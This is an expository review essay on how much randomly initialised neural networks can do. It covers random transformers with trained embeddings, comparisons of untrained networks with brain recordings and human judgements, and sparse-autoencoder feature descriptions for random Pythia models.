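Zhong and Andreas trained only the readout of a random transformer, and it got 0.4% of held-out modular addition problems right. When they also trained the input embeddings, leaving every layer in between random, it got 100% right.

A transformer adds a vector encoding each token's position to that token's embedding, then passes the result through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens. It computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every token so far, and the better a token's key matches the query, the more of that token's content it adds to the current one. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, an output matrix called the unembedding scores every possible next token.

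Zhong and Andreas set all the weights inside the layers at random and trained only the token embeddings, position embeddings and unembedding. For modular addition, the model had about 204,000 trainable parameters and 25.2 million frozen ones. Such a model has learned from data, so it isn't an untrained baseline, but it shows what random layers can compute once training has fitted their inputs and outputs to them.

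### Four tasks

The models had two layers and were tested on four tasks. One was modular addition, again with remainders after division by 199. In the needle-in-a-haystack task, the model read up to 30 pairs of markers and values, then one of the markers again, and had to give that marker's value. The other two tasks were adding ten-digit numbers, written with the last digit first, and judging whether a string of up to 60 parentheses was balanced. The table gives median test accuracy over ten runs.

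| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

The wide random models did as well as fully trained ones. The 92.3% figure is probably due to imperfect training settings. At width 16, the random models did much worse than fully trained ones on modular and decimal addition, so training the inner layers mainly let narrower models do these tasks.

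Parenthesis balancing is the weakest evidence of the four. A readout alone did well on it, and a model with a plain running sum in place of attention reached 97.3%, but got only 17.7% on the needle task.

Which embeddings had to be trained also depended on the task. With a random unembedding, trained input embeddings were enough for every task except modular addition, where test accuracy was 1.2%. With random position embeddings, accuracy still reached 100% on modular addition but dropped to 48.5% on decimal addition.

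Zhong and Andreas then examined how the random models solved the tasks, and found mechanisms also seen in fully trained networks. For example, in the sequence a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b, the right answer is 2. In the first layer, each value attended to the marker before it, so the position of the 2 also carried information about b. In the second layer, the final b attended to that position and picked up the 2. This pattern closely resembles an induction head, a mechanism that researchers had found in trained language models. Here the query and key weights were random, but the trained embeddings made them produce the pattern.

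In the modular addition model, the embeddings of the numbers formed a circle, as they do in fully trained models. The model received no explicit information that the numbers have an order or that 198 is next to 0.

### Where it breaks down

Transformers with random inner weights did badly at memorising arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random value to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers and trained models of width 128 to memorise them. The fully trained model got 80.54% right, and the one with random inner weights got 4.53%. The gap is partly because the random model had fewer trainable parameters, but it also stored less in each one, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88.

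They also trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A random model of width 512 had a loss of 2.64, and a fully trained model had a loss of 1.35. These losses are equivalent to picking the next token from about 14 equally likely options and about four, respectively. The random model's loss was roughly that of a fully trained model of width 32. The random model's stories were mostly grammatical and kept to the subject, a boy called Max and his tower of blocks, but they made little sense. Adding layers didn't help, and four random layers did slightly worse than two.

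### Subspace selection

Their explanation for both the successes and the failures is what they call subspace selection. A frozen layer with two units is enough to show the idea. Suppose its random weights are (2, 1) and (1, 3):

A = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂)

B = max(0, x₁ + 3x₂)

The output is A + B, and the task is to compute the absolute value of a number t. Training can change only the embedding, which sets the direction along which t enters the layer. If t enters as (0.8t, −0.6t), then 2x₁ + x₂ equals t and x₁ + 3x₂ equals −t. For t = −5, A is 0 and B is 5, so the output is 5, and the output is likewise |t| for every other t. If t enters as (0.4t, 0.2t), the output is 2·max(0, t), which is 0 for all negative numbers. The layer computes a different function in each case, although its weights are the same.

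A layer of width 1,024 has many more directions. Training moves the embeddings into a small subspace where the frozen layers happen to compute something close to the target. What the layers do outside that subspace no longer matters, because no input goes there. The unembedding reads only the output directions that carry the answer.

To check this, Zhong and Andreas measured the share of the activations' variance that lay along the ten directions with the most variance. For modular addition, this share was 72.9% in the random model's embeddings and 44.7% after its second layer, compared with 42.0% and 13.8% in the fully trained model. The ten most variable neurons accounted for only about 3% of the variance in the random model, so the computation was low-dimensional but spread over many neurons. In the needle task, by contrast, the top ten directions held 30.0% of the variance after the first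 layer of the random model and 83.5% in the fully trained one.

In a second, more direct test, they trained the embeddings of a large random transformer to imitate the outputs of smaller random transformers. This worked for narrow targets, but the error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32. By contrast, all four algorithmic tasks have solutions in a small, fixed number of dimensions (six are enough for modular addition).

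*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) proposes that subspace selection is caused by rank collapse, in which the activations of different tokens become more alike from layer to layer in deep random transformers. On decimal addition, random transformers with trained embeddings scored 100% with two layers and 23.5% with eight. Rank collapse explains this drop well, but it probably isn't the whole explanation for subspace selection, because in the modular addition model the variance was most concentrated in the embeddings themselves, before the first frozen layer.

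### Was the ability already there?

Zhong and Andreas conclude that "the randomly initialized model can already perform the target task", up to a choice of encoding. They showed that some embeddings make the frozen layers solve the task. The qualification about encoding matters a lot, because in the two-unit example different embeddings make the same frozen layer compute two different functions. It would be odd to say that the layer could already compute absolute values when choosing (0.8, −0.6) made it do so.

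For modular addition, arranging the numbers in a circle may provide much of the solution. If the numbers 0 to 11 are on a clock face, the midpoint between 5 and 9 lies in the direction of 7, and twice 7 is 14, or 2 on the clock, which is the right answer. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 on the clock has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7. Attention with equal scores computes the midpoint, and the output layer only has to identify that line. The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock. The six-dimensional solution therefore uses three circles.

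Very little in this procedure requires special weights. Attention averages its inputs when it weights them equally, and random nonlinear units distinguish directions well. Measurements of the random model, however, suggested that it uses a related algorithm, the "Clock", which also starts with numbers on a circle but multiplies their coordinates instead of averaging them.

Research on other kinds of models supports this objection only indirectly. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) proves that kernel machines, which have no layers, can solve modular arithmetic by the same kind of circular method if given suitable features. The proof covers machines trained on every possible sum, and the extension to unseen sums is a conjecture.

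Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, measured how much time a good encoding saves in networks whose inner weights do learn. Their main task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects and identify the result among 120 possibilities. Ordinary networks memorised the training examples within 400 steps but typically took 64,050 steps to generalise. From the task's symmetry, the researchers calculated in advance a 16-dimensional subspace of the 120-dimensional input space. Networks with embeddings and output weights confined to this subspace generalised in 150 steps. With a random subspace of the same size, median test accuracy never rose above 0.8%. For modular addition, the same calculation gives circles. The result suggests that nearly all of the delay before generalising went into finding the encoding, but it doesn't show that random inner layers would have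 been enough.

The needle task best supports Zhong and Andreas's reading. Each sequence pairs markers and values afresh, so no embedding can store the answer. The frozen attention has to compare the final marker with earlier ones at run time. Embeddings can make this comparison easy but can't perform it. The model therefore had a general ability to compare tokens from the start. This ability comes more from the design of attention than from particular random weights, since the models succeeded consistently across random restarts.

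A further experiment could separate the two contributions by moving trained embeddings to a second random transformer with a different seed and retraining only the unembedding. If accuracy stayed high, the encoding would contain a solution that works with almost any random layers. If it collapsed, the solution would depend on the particular weights. Until someone does this, Heap and colleagues' wording, that training a few parameters can shape a random transformer's behaviour to a surprising extent, seems safer to me than "already".

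Earlier work on pruned networks raised the same question. Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis (2018) holds that a large random network contains small subnetworks which, when trained alone, match the whole network's accuracy. Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, did not train the weights at all and, as Zhong and Andreas recount, found subnetworks of untrained networks that were about as accurate as a fully trained network. But finding the right subnetwork takes a search, and a search guided by labelled data is a form of learning. In a network with 25 million weights, choosing which ones to keep means setting 25 million yes-or-no values, which leaves plenty of room to encode the solution.

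### Any smooth function from a prompt

In August 2026, Hsu and Lai proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a random transformer with a single attention layer can approximate any function in a broad class if it receives the right prompt. They train neither the layers nor the embeddings. The functions must not change too abruptly, and their inputs must come from a bounded, smooth surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The prompt is "soft", meaning it consists of vectors of arbitrary numbers rather than words.

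The construction starts with n samples of the target function, each an input xᵢ with its value yᵢ. A classical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, predicts the value at a new point x by averaging the yᵢ, with more weight on nearby samples:

f̂(x) = (k₁y₁ + … + kₙyₙ) / (k₁ + … + kₙ), where kᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

The number h sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. Suppose f(0) = 1, f(1) = 3 and h = 0.5. At x = 0.25, the two weights are 0.88 and 0.32, and the estimate is 1.54.

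Attention also computes a weighted average, with weights that are exponentials of its scores. Hsu and Lai therefore choose one prompt vector pᵢ per sample so that attention reproduces the estimator. The score that the query x gives to pᵢ has the form x·(Apᵢ) + b·pᵢ, and the value that pᵢ contributes to the average is c·pᵢ. The random weights determine the matrix A and the vectors b and c. The prompt vector has to satisfy

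Apᵢ = xᵢ / h²

b·pᵢ = −‖xᵢ‖² / 2h² + β

c·pᵢ = yᵢ

With these values, the score equals −‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h² plus terms that are the same for every sample and so cancel in the average. The constant β is there because the query also attends to itself, and a large β makes that contribution negligible.

For points in three-dimensional space, this is a system of five equations, and a model of width 256 has 256 unknowns. The system has no solution only if the equations contradict one another, and the probability of that is zero when the random weights are normally distributed.

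For a smooth function on the surface of a sphere, the average squared error of the approximation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompt vectors, so halving the error takes about four times as many vectors. In simulations, the prompted random transformers performed almost exactly like the classical estimator.

With suitable prompts, the same random network could approximate the rainfall or the altitude at every point on a globe. The information about both would come from the prompts, since each prompt vector contains one input together with its correct output, and the random layer contributes only a way of averaging. The proof concerns a much simpler model than Zhong and Andreas's, with one attention layer and no feed-forward network, but it shows that the existence of a suitable encoding is little evidence of what the weights contain. Failures are more informative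 because they indicate which tasks are hard for random layers at a given width.

A failed search does not show that no solution exists. When Hsu and Lai used gradient descent to search for a prompt for a fully random network, they found nothing useful, although their formula supplied a good one. They attribute this to numerical problems caused by the large random weights. Training only the embeddings could likewise miss encodings that exist.

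### Which parts need training

Dong and colleagues froze only part of the network. They compared a fully trained transformer with three versions that each had one component fixed at random and the rest trainable. The first had random feed-forward networks. The second had random query and key weights, so attention still depended on the tokens, but only through random comparisons. The third, called MixiT, mixed tokens in fixed random proportions regardless of their content.

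| Model | Retrieval | k-hop | Memorisation | Wikipedia text (log perplexity, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 100% | 99.99% | 100% | 2.78 |
| Random feed-forward networks | 100% | 99.89% | 19% | – |
| Random queries and keys | 97.01% | 96.73% | 69% | 3.07 |
| Fixed random mixing | 11.24% | 48.58% | 67% | 3.73 |

The needle task tests retrieval, and k-hop requires several retrievals in a row. Both need attention that responds to the content of the tokens, but the query and key weights can be random. The model with random queries and keys even formed induction heads. Training can produce an induction head by adjusting other parts of the network, so finding one in a trained network doesn't prove that training shaped the query and key weights.

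Memorisation relied most on the feed-forward networks. Freezing them halved the number of trainable parameters, but storage per trainable parameter also fell, from 2.98 bits to 1.13.

Dong and colleagues describe the language results as competitive when queries and keys are random. On Wikipedia text, the model with random queries and keys had a perplexity of 22, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 22 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was 16 with full training and 42 with fixed mixing. On a second collection of web text, the gap was smaller, with a perplexity of 24 for random queries and keys and 21 for trained ones.

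MixiT scored 100% on both modular and decimal addition, so fixed mixing was enough for these tasks. The running-sum model scored only 26.4% on decimal addition. MixiT probably did better because it has many attention heads, each with its own random mixture, and the trained feed-forward networks can pick out the useful ones.

Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, report an effect of architecture that could easily be mistaken for an effect of learning. They trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to three-digit numbers and then switched off the feed-forward part. An ordinary model still got 11.9% of the output digits right. A mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to one of four small feed-forward networks, got 44.3%, so its attention was doing more of the computation. This did not depend on the router learning to give each small network its own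 speciality, because models with a frozen random router also solved the task perfectly and got 49.1% after the same removal. The difference between the learned and random routers is well within the variation between runs.

Trained inner layers can still outperform random ones. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, took six layers from Gemma 4 31B, a language model trained on text, froze them, and trained a small interface around them for tasks on strings of bits. The baseline was a random transformer of the same width and depth. When copying bits, the pretrained layers had an error rate of 18%, and two random transformers had 28% and 31%. On binary addition, the error rates were 21% for the pretrained layers and 38% for the random baseline. Guessing gives 50%. With six layers, some of the random transformers' disadvantage may come from rank collapse, which a better-scaled initialisation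 could reduce.

Depth can't explain the result on a simulated robot task, because Bektursun used only one frozen layer there. The model succeeded in 60% of attempts on average with the pretrained layer, and in about 1% when the same layer had random weights. Two of the three pretrained runs peaked at 96% and 88%, but the third never succeeded.

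## Untrained networks compared with brains and human judgements

Neuroscientists also train readouts on network activations, but to predict recorded brain activity instead of labels. They often include untrained networks for comparison, and these can predict the activity surprisingly well.

### How an encoding score is computed

An encoding score measures how well a network's activations predict brain activity. In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) computed these scores for 51 people who listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in an fMRI scanner. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons by several seconds. In this study, it recorded a value every two seconds for each of 26,164 small cubes of the brain, called voxels.

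The researchers gave the same text to a language model and saved its activations at each of the 15,435 words. They spread each unit's activations over time to imitate the delayed blood response, then took one value per scan. This gave a list of activations xₜ for every scan t. For each voxel, a method called ridge regression finds the weights β that minimise

Σ (yₜ − β·xₜ)² + λ‖β‖²

where yₜ is the voxel's recorded value and λ sets the penalty on large weights.

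The audiobook was played in nine runs of about ten minutes each. Pasquiou and colleagues fitted the weights on seven runs, chose λ on another and tested the predictions on the remaining run. They repeated this with the runs in rotated roles and averaged the results. The score is the correlation r between predicted and recorded values. A score of 0.3 means the predictions account for at most 9% of the variation, since 0.3² is 0.09.

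Like a probe, the regression learns from data, so it can make use of random features.

### Untrained language models

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues found that trained language models could predict brain responses to language almost as well as the noise in the recordings allowed. Ware (2024) recounts in *The Hidden Knowledge of Untrained Neural Language Models* that untrained models reached about half of that maximum. Architectures that predicted brain responses well before training also tended to do so after training. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the human cortex might similarly start with enough structure to make learning a language relatively quick.

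Their datasets had at most nine participants each, and their models differed in size and training text. Pasquiou and colleagues trained several kinds of model on the same text and compared each with an untrained version. Every untrained model predicted brain activity better than chance, including one that only assigned a fixed random vector to each word. The vectors contain no information about meaning, but a word gets the same vector every time, so the regression can learn the typical brain response to "prince" from seven runs and use it to predict activity in another. Training still helped and changed the ranking. The untrained LSTM did better than the untrained transformers, but the trained transformers did best.

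Repeated words probably don't explain Schrimpf and colleagues' result. They checked for overfitting to common words, and random word vectors predicted brain activity poorly in their data. Ware notes that the two studies conflict on this, but could not tell which of their many differences caused the conflict.

Ware describes an experiment in which Hosseini and colleagues redrew the first layer of an untrained GPT-2 from a simple normal distribution. The model then no longer predicted brain activity above chance. The untrained model's score therefore depended on how the researchers drew its random weights, not on architecture alone.

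Ware tested whether untrained models predict brain activity because they carry simple features of words. Linear readouts could predict parts of speech and word frequencies from the activations of untrained GPT-2 models, though less well than from those of trained ones. But the brain predictions improved in deeper layers while the predictions of word features got worse, so these features can only be part of the explanation.

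The effect of training also varies by brain region, which an average over the whole brain would hide. Ware reads Pasquiou and colleagues' brain maps as showing that trained models predicted activity clearly better than untrained ones in some regions, while in others both predicted it well and training made no significant difference.

### Time, position and length

An encoding score can also come from anything that happens to vary together in the network and the brain. One source is temporal autocorrelation, the tendency of successive scans to resemble each other. Suppose neighbouring scans have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further scan. If the test scans are scattered among the training scans, copying the value of a neighbouring scan gives a score of 0.9 with no information about the stimulus. Copying the value of a scan 20 scans away gives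 0.12.

Brain scans taken close together in time tend to be similar, which can raise an untrained network's score. When the network reads a continuous text, successive inputs share most of their context, so its activations may also change gradually and indicate which scans are close together. Testing on whole held-out runs, as Pasquiou and colleagues did, removes most of this advantage.

Position and length cause similar trouble. Brain responses may build up over a sentence or drift over a session, and a transformer's activations also carry each token's position. Attention can add information about length, because with random weights it often comes close to averaging the tokens so far, and an average of 16 unrelated vectors typically has half the magnitude of an average of four. A regression could then predict a response that grows with sentence length without any information about the sentence's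 meaning. Researchers can rule this out by adding position and length to the regression as separate predictors and measuring how much the network's activations add to the prediction.

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used several controls of this kind. Its brain analysis included 21 people who had learned unfamiliar video games in a scanner. The researchers described each game state in text, gave the descriptions to open language models from the Qwen3.5 family, and recorded the activations at the last input token, before the models produced any output.

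Their regression had separate predictors for key presses, for the game and level, and for elapsed time, and they scored the model only on the part of the prediction that came from its activations. To reduce autocorrelation, they replaced each scan's value yₜ with yₜ − ρyₜ₋₁, where ρ is the typical correlation between neighbouring scans. They also tested on game levels not used to fit the regression.

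With these controls, the correlations for trained models were 6.4 to 6.9 times those for copies with random weights, across three model sizes. Trained models had higher correlations in all six groups of brain regions. Shuffling the order of the trained model's activations within a game episode lowered its prediction scores substantially, so the predictions depended on what was happening from moment to moment.

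The ratio needs care because the correlations were small, only about 0.07 to 0.10 for the strongest models, even in visual areas. When the untrained score is close to zero, a small change in it changes the ratio greatly. For example, 0.065 is 6.5 times 0.010 but only 4.3 times 0.015. The share of the available gain would be more stable, but calculating it requires the best possible score, which researchers usually estimate by repeating a stimulus. But here every player created a different sequence of events. On one level, half of the players had made a unique series of moves within about four steps.

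A large gap also doesn't show that the models planned or learned as the players did. Cutting the model's history of the game to a tenth lowered the scores only modestly, and giving it the rules made little difference. Botos and colleagues conclude that they were measuring how the model represents the current situation. Training doesn't always produce a gap, either, since networks that had learned to play the same games predicted brain activity about as well as the random language models.

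### Number and face units without training

In 2021, Kim and colleagues found units in untrained image networks that respond most strongly to a particular number of dots, and Baek and colleagues found units that respond more strongly to faces than to other images. By Ware's account, the face units also responded this way to new sets of images. Disrupting the overall arrangement of a face weakened their response more than disrupting its local details did, so they were not simply detecting individual features. A classifier that used only these units, 1.1% of the final layer, distinguished faces from other images about as well as one that used the whole layer.

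Finding a face unit or a number unit in a trained network is therefore no evidence that training produced it. But training may still change how the network as a whole encodes number. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* by comparing untrained copies of AlexNet, an image network, with copies trained to recognise objects. They used sets of dot pictures that controlled in turn for dot size, total dot area and spread, because pictures with more dots usually also have more ink or a wider pattern.

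Number-selective units made up 7.7% of the untrained network and 5.7% of the trained one, though those in the trained network were more sharply tuned. A linear readout picked the picture with more dots 84.5% of the time on the untrained network and 85.4% on the trained one. Training thus closed only about 6% of the gap between the untrained network's accuracy and a perfect score.

The result was different on a harder task, in which each picture had black and white dots and the readout had to pick the picture with the higher proportion of white. In some pairs, that picture had fewer white dots, such as three out of four compared with five out of ten. On these pairs, the readout scored 49.9% on the untrained network, which is chance, and 60.6% on the trained one. Young children also perform near chance when these cues conflict, and older children do better.

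Cho and colleagues trace the difference to how the activations represent the two quantities. The activations move mainly along one set of directions when the number of dots changes and along another when the proportion changes. These two sets are closer together in untrained networks, so the quantities are harder to separate. Training increased the angle between them in all 12 architectures tested, and it reduced the overlap between responses to different combinations of number and proportion.

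The researchers then changed the angle directly in trained networks. When the angle was wider, removing the directions for one quantity did less damage to the readout of the other, and ordinary decoding accuracy hardly changed.

The kind of training also matters. Training on shuffled labels left the two quantities less separate than in an untrained network, so the untrained network is not always the worst case. Training on computer-generated patterns, without labels or photographs, separated them more than label-free training on photographs did, so the benefit does not require training on natural scenes.

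The score on conflicting pairs can mislead, and it can't be interpreted without the score on pairs where the cues agree. A network trained on pictures of random noise scored 72.5% on the conflicting pairs, well above the 60.6% for the network trained on objects. When the cues agreed, it scored only 52.3%, against 78.9%. In every conflicting pair the correct picture has fewer white dots, so a readout biased towards fewer white dots would do well on those pairs and badly on the rest. Cho and colleagues leave the cause open.

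### Agreement between networks

Image networks with different architectures and training data tend to develop similar representations, which could mean that they have all learned the same facts about the visual world. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, tested this explanation with 162 image models and untrained versions of all 79 distinct architectures among them.

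For each network, the researchers measured how similar its activations were for every pair of 22,248 photographs of objects. They broke these similarities into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a score. One dimension might give high scores to food and another to round things. A dimension's universality is how closely it matches a dimension in each of the other networks, averaged across those networks and corrected for chance.

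Mean universality was 0.196 for trained networks. Untrained networks scored 0.047 when matched against the trained ones, barely above the 0.030 for pure noise, but 0.223 when matched against one another. They shared dimensions with one another about as much as trained networks do, but the dimensions were different. Similarity between networks can therefore come from the images and from what the architectures have in common, and is not by itself a sign of learning.

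Mahner and colleagues also compared the networks with recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area that responds to objects, and with human choices of the odd one out among three pictures. Chance accuracy on the odd-one-out task is 33.3%.

| Measure | Untrained networks | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with recorded IT activity | 0.162 | 0.355 |
| Mean accuracy in predicting odd-one-out choices | 35.2% | 43.8% |
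| Correlation between a network's universality and its IT score | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Correlation between a network's universality and its odd-one-out accuracy | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Trained networks came closer to human choices than untrained ones, averaging 10.5 percentage points above chance compared with 1.9. The bottom row doesn't show this difference because it only compares networks within each group. It shows that among untrained networks, as among trained ones, those that share more structure with the others come closer to human choices. For IT cortex, by contrast, untrained networks reached nearly half of the trained networks' correlation, but their shared structure gave no indication of which of them would predict the cortex best.

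The right measure therefore depends on the claim. Accuracy is the relevant measure for the claim that training brings networks closer to human judgements, and the accuracy gap supports that claim. The correlation of 0.67 is a serious problem for the claim that networks resemble people because they have all learned the same structure, since the untrained networks had learned nothing. That correlation needs checking, though, because one untrained architecture had almost no shared structure, and a single outlier can distort a correlation across 79 networks.

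Mahner and colleagues asked people to label the dimensions as visual, semantic, both or neither, and tried to predict the photographs' scores on each dimension from the first layer of an untrained network. The accuracy of these predictions was a fair guide to which dimensions people had called visual, but no guide to which they had called semantic. An untrained network is therefore probably a hard baseline to beat for claims about colour or texture and a much easier one for claims about kinds of object, although deeper random layers might do better than the first.

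## Feature-finding and labelling tools applied to random models

Mahner and colleagues had only 50 dimensions to label, so they could ask people to do it. The tools researchers use on language models find hundreds of thousands of features, so a second language model writes the labels. Features from random models also get good labels, although researchers often treat good labels as evidence that the tool has found concepts the model learned in training.

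### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has units. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and only a few features are active at a time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It has a large dictionary of directions d₁, …, dₘ and rewrites each list of activations x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

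x̂ = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Its encoder computes the amounts z₁, …, zₘ from x, with negative values set to zero. Its decoder holds the directions. Training adjusts both to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using features. The training data contain no labels, so the SAE's training does not depend on which concepts a researcher hopes to find.

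Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activations as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Both are exact, but the L1 penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single direction, so training favours the single direction. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and instead keeps the k largest coefficients for each token and sets the rest to zero.

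### Scoring the descriptions

In auto-interpretability, a language model reads the passages of text on which a feature is most active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model then uses that description to predict where the feature is active in a new set of examples.

This test has two common versions. In detection, the model is given whole passages and picks out the ones that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model classifies whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. If the description is "the word 'tasks'", a passage with "tasks" marked is a correct example, and the same passage with "captcha" marked is incorrect. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

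### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five variants of each model: the trained model, the step-0 checkpoint, re-randomised models with and without the trained embeddings, and the trained model with noise in place of its input embeddings. Every SAE was a TopK SAE with k = 32 and 64 dictionary entries per unit of the model's width, or 262,144 entries per layer in the largest model. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, to describe and score 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE.

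At every model size, the trained and random variants had similar score curves, and the noise variant was near chance. The paper also lists individual fuzzing scores for 16 features from each variant of the largest model, two from each of eight layers. These scores average 0.85 for the trained model, between 0.84 and 0.87 for the three random variants, and 0.49 for the noise variant. The table splits these averages by depth and adds a measure, explained below, of how many different tokens activate a feature.

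| Variant of Pythia-6.9B | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step-0 checkpoint | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise in place of input embeddings | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

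Each cell averages the scores of only eight features, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Still, the trained model scores highest in the early layers and, apart from the noise variant, lowest in the later ones.

The similarity held when Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary size and k, and when they trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for trained and random models. The description scores weren't very sensitive to SAE quality. A small SAE, with a dictionary only twice the model's width and k = 4, was clearly worse at reconstructing activations but got similar description scores.

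A high score doesn't guarantee that the description is right. One feature in layer 16 of a re-randomised model is described as "Polite expressions of gratitude" and scores 0.946. Its published examples share the letters "cou", in words such as "couple" and the French "parcourez", and have nothing to do with gratitude.

Heap and colleagues suspect that weight size explains why the re-randomised models came closer to the trained model than the step-0 checkpoint did. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which the next layer reads. A feed-forward network multiplies its input by two weight matrices, so doubling the weights in both makes its output roughly four times as large. The total stays close to the token's embedding for many layers if the weights are small, but the layers' outputs soon dominate if the weights are large. Re-randomising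 keeps the trained size of each matrix, so the total should grow more like the trained model's. Heap and colleagues did not test this separately. A simple test would be to rescale the step-0 weights to their trained size and train the SAEs again.

### Single tokens and broader features

Heap and colleagues suspected that the features differed in kind despite their similar scores. For each feature, they computed the share p of its total activation that fell on each token in the vocabulary, and then the entropy of these shares, −Σ p log p. The entropy is zero if the feature responds to only one token, and it rises as the activation spreads over more tokens.

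Entropy stayed low at every depth in the random models but rose with depth in the trained model. In the random models, one layer-24 feature responds only to "vegetables" and scores 0.960, and one layer-28 feature responds only to the ampersand and scores 1.000. In the trained model, a layer-20 feature responds to parts of surnames such as Dunham, Jolie and Colman, with an entropy of 0.639 and a score of 0.900.

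Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and high scores. The noise variant's features also had high entropy, but they responded to many tokens with no common theme, and their descriptions scored at chance. Heap and colleagues treat entropy as a rough measure of abstractness, but it can't distinguish a concept from an arbitrary mixture, such as the step-0 feature described as responding to "core", "climbing", "bot" and "filtration".

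Some SAE researchers replied that the similar scores were unsurprising, because a feature that responds to one token is the easiest kind to describe. This explains the result well, but it also supports the paper's main point, because simple features raise the average score, which can then fall as a model learns more complex ones. The trained model's lower scores in later layers fit this pattern. Heap and colleagues recommend reporting random baselines routinely, with measures of how abstract the features are. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

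### Where the structure comes from

The paper offers two possible causes. The input may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or random layers may add such structure themselves.

Multiplying by a single random matrix preserves the features in the input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z contains a few active features and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the same features are active in the same amounts and only their directions have changed. An SAE could in principle find them just as well as before. This argument doesn't cover nonlinear layers, so Heap and colleagues tested those with artificial data.

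They packed 512 features into 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed the data through a small random network. For comparison, they did the same with normally distributed noise that had the same mean and spread. They then trained SAEs on the networks' inputs and outputs and measured how few features the SAEs needed to reach a given reconstruction quality.

The SAEs needed far fewer features for the structured inputs than for the noise inputs. The difference was much smaller for the outputs, so random layers seem to produce fairly sparse activations whatever they receive. The results for real word vectors were similar. Their advantage over noise was smaller than the artificial data's, and both became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues found some support for each cause and left open which one matters more in transformers.

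Preservation is probably the more important of the two for the description scores. Each position holds exactly one token, which is about as sparse as an input can be. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the largest model's SAEs had roughly five dictionary entries per token. The embeddings don't need to be trained, since the step-0 and fully re-randomised models scored well with random ones, but each token needs to have the same embedding every time it appears. Scores fell to chance in the noise variant, which removed that consistency but kept the fully trained layers. Random layers may make activations sparser, but a feature can only be described well if it also corresponds to something in the text.

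### Comparisons that found a difference

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2023) trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a one-layer transformer and another on a copy with random weights. Many features from the random copy responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or the full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

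*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen et al., 2024) uses models trained on records of board games. In these games, researchers know in advance which properties a good feature might represent, such as a knight on F3. SAEs trained on the game-playing models recovered such properties much better than SAEs trained on random models.

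These results conflict with Heap and colleagues' less than they first appear to. Bricken and colleagues also found single-token features in the random model, but they looked at the remaining features separately instead of averaging over all of them. Karvonen and colleagues checked features against the board position. A feature that responds to one move in the record usually carries little information about the position, so it scores low on that test even if it is easy to describe. Model size and depth also differed, so the choice of measure may not fully explain the different results.

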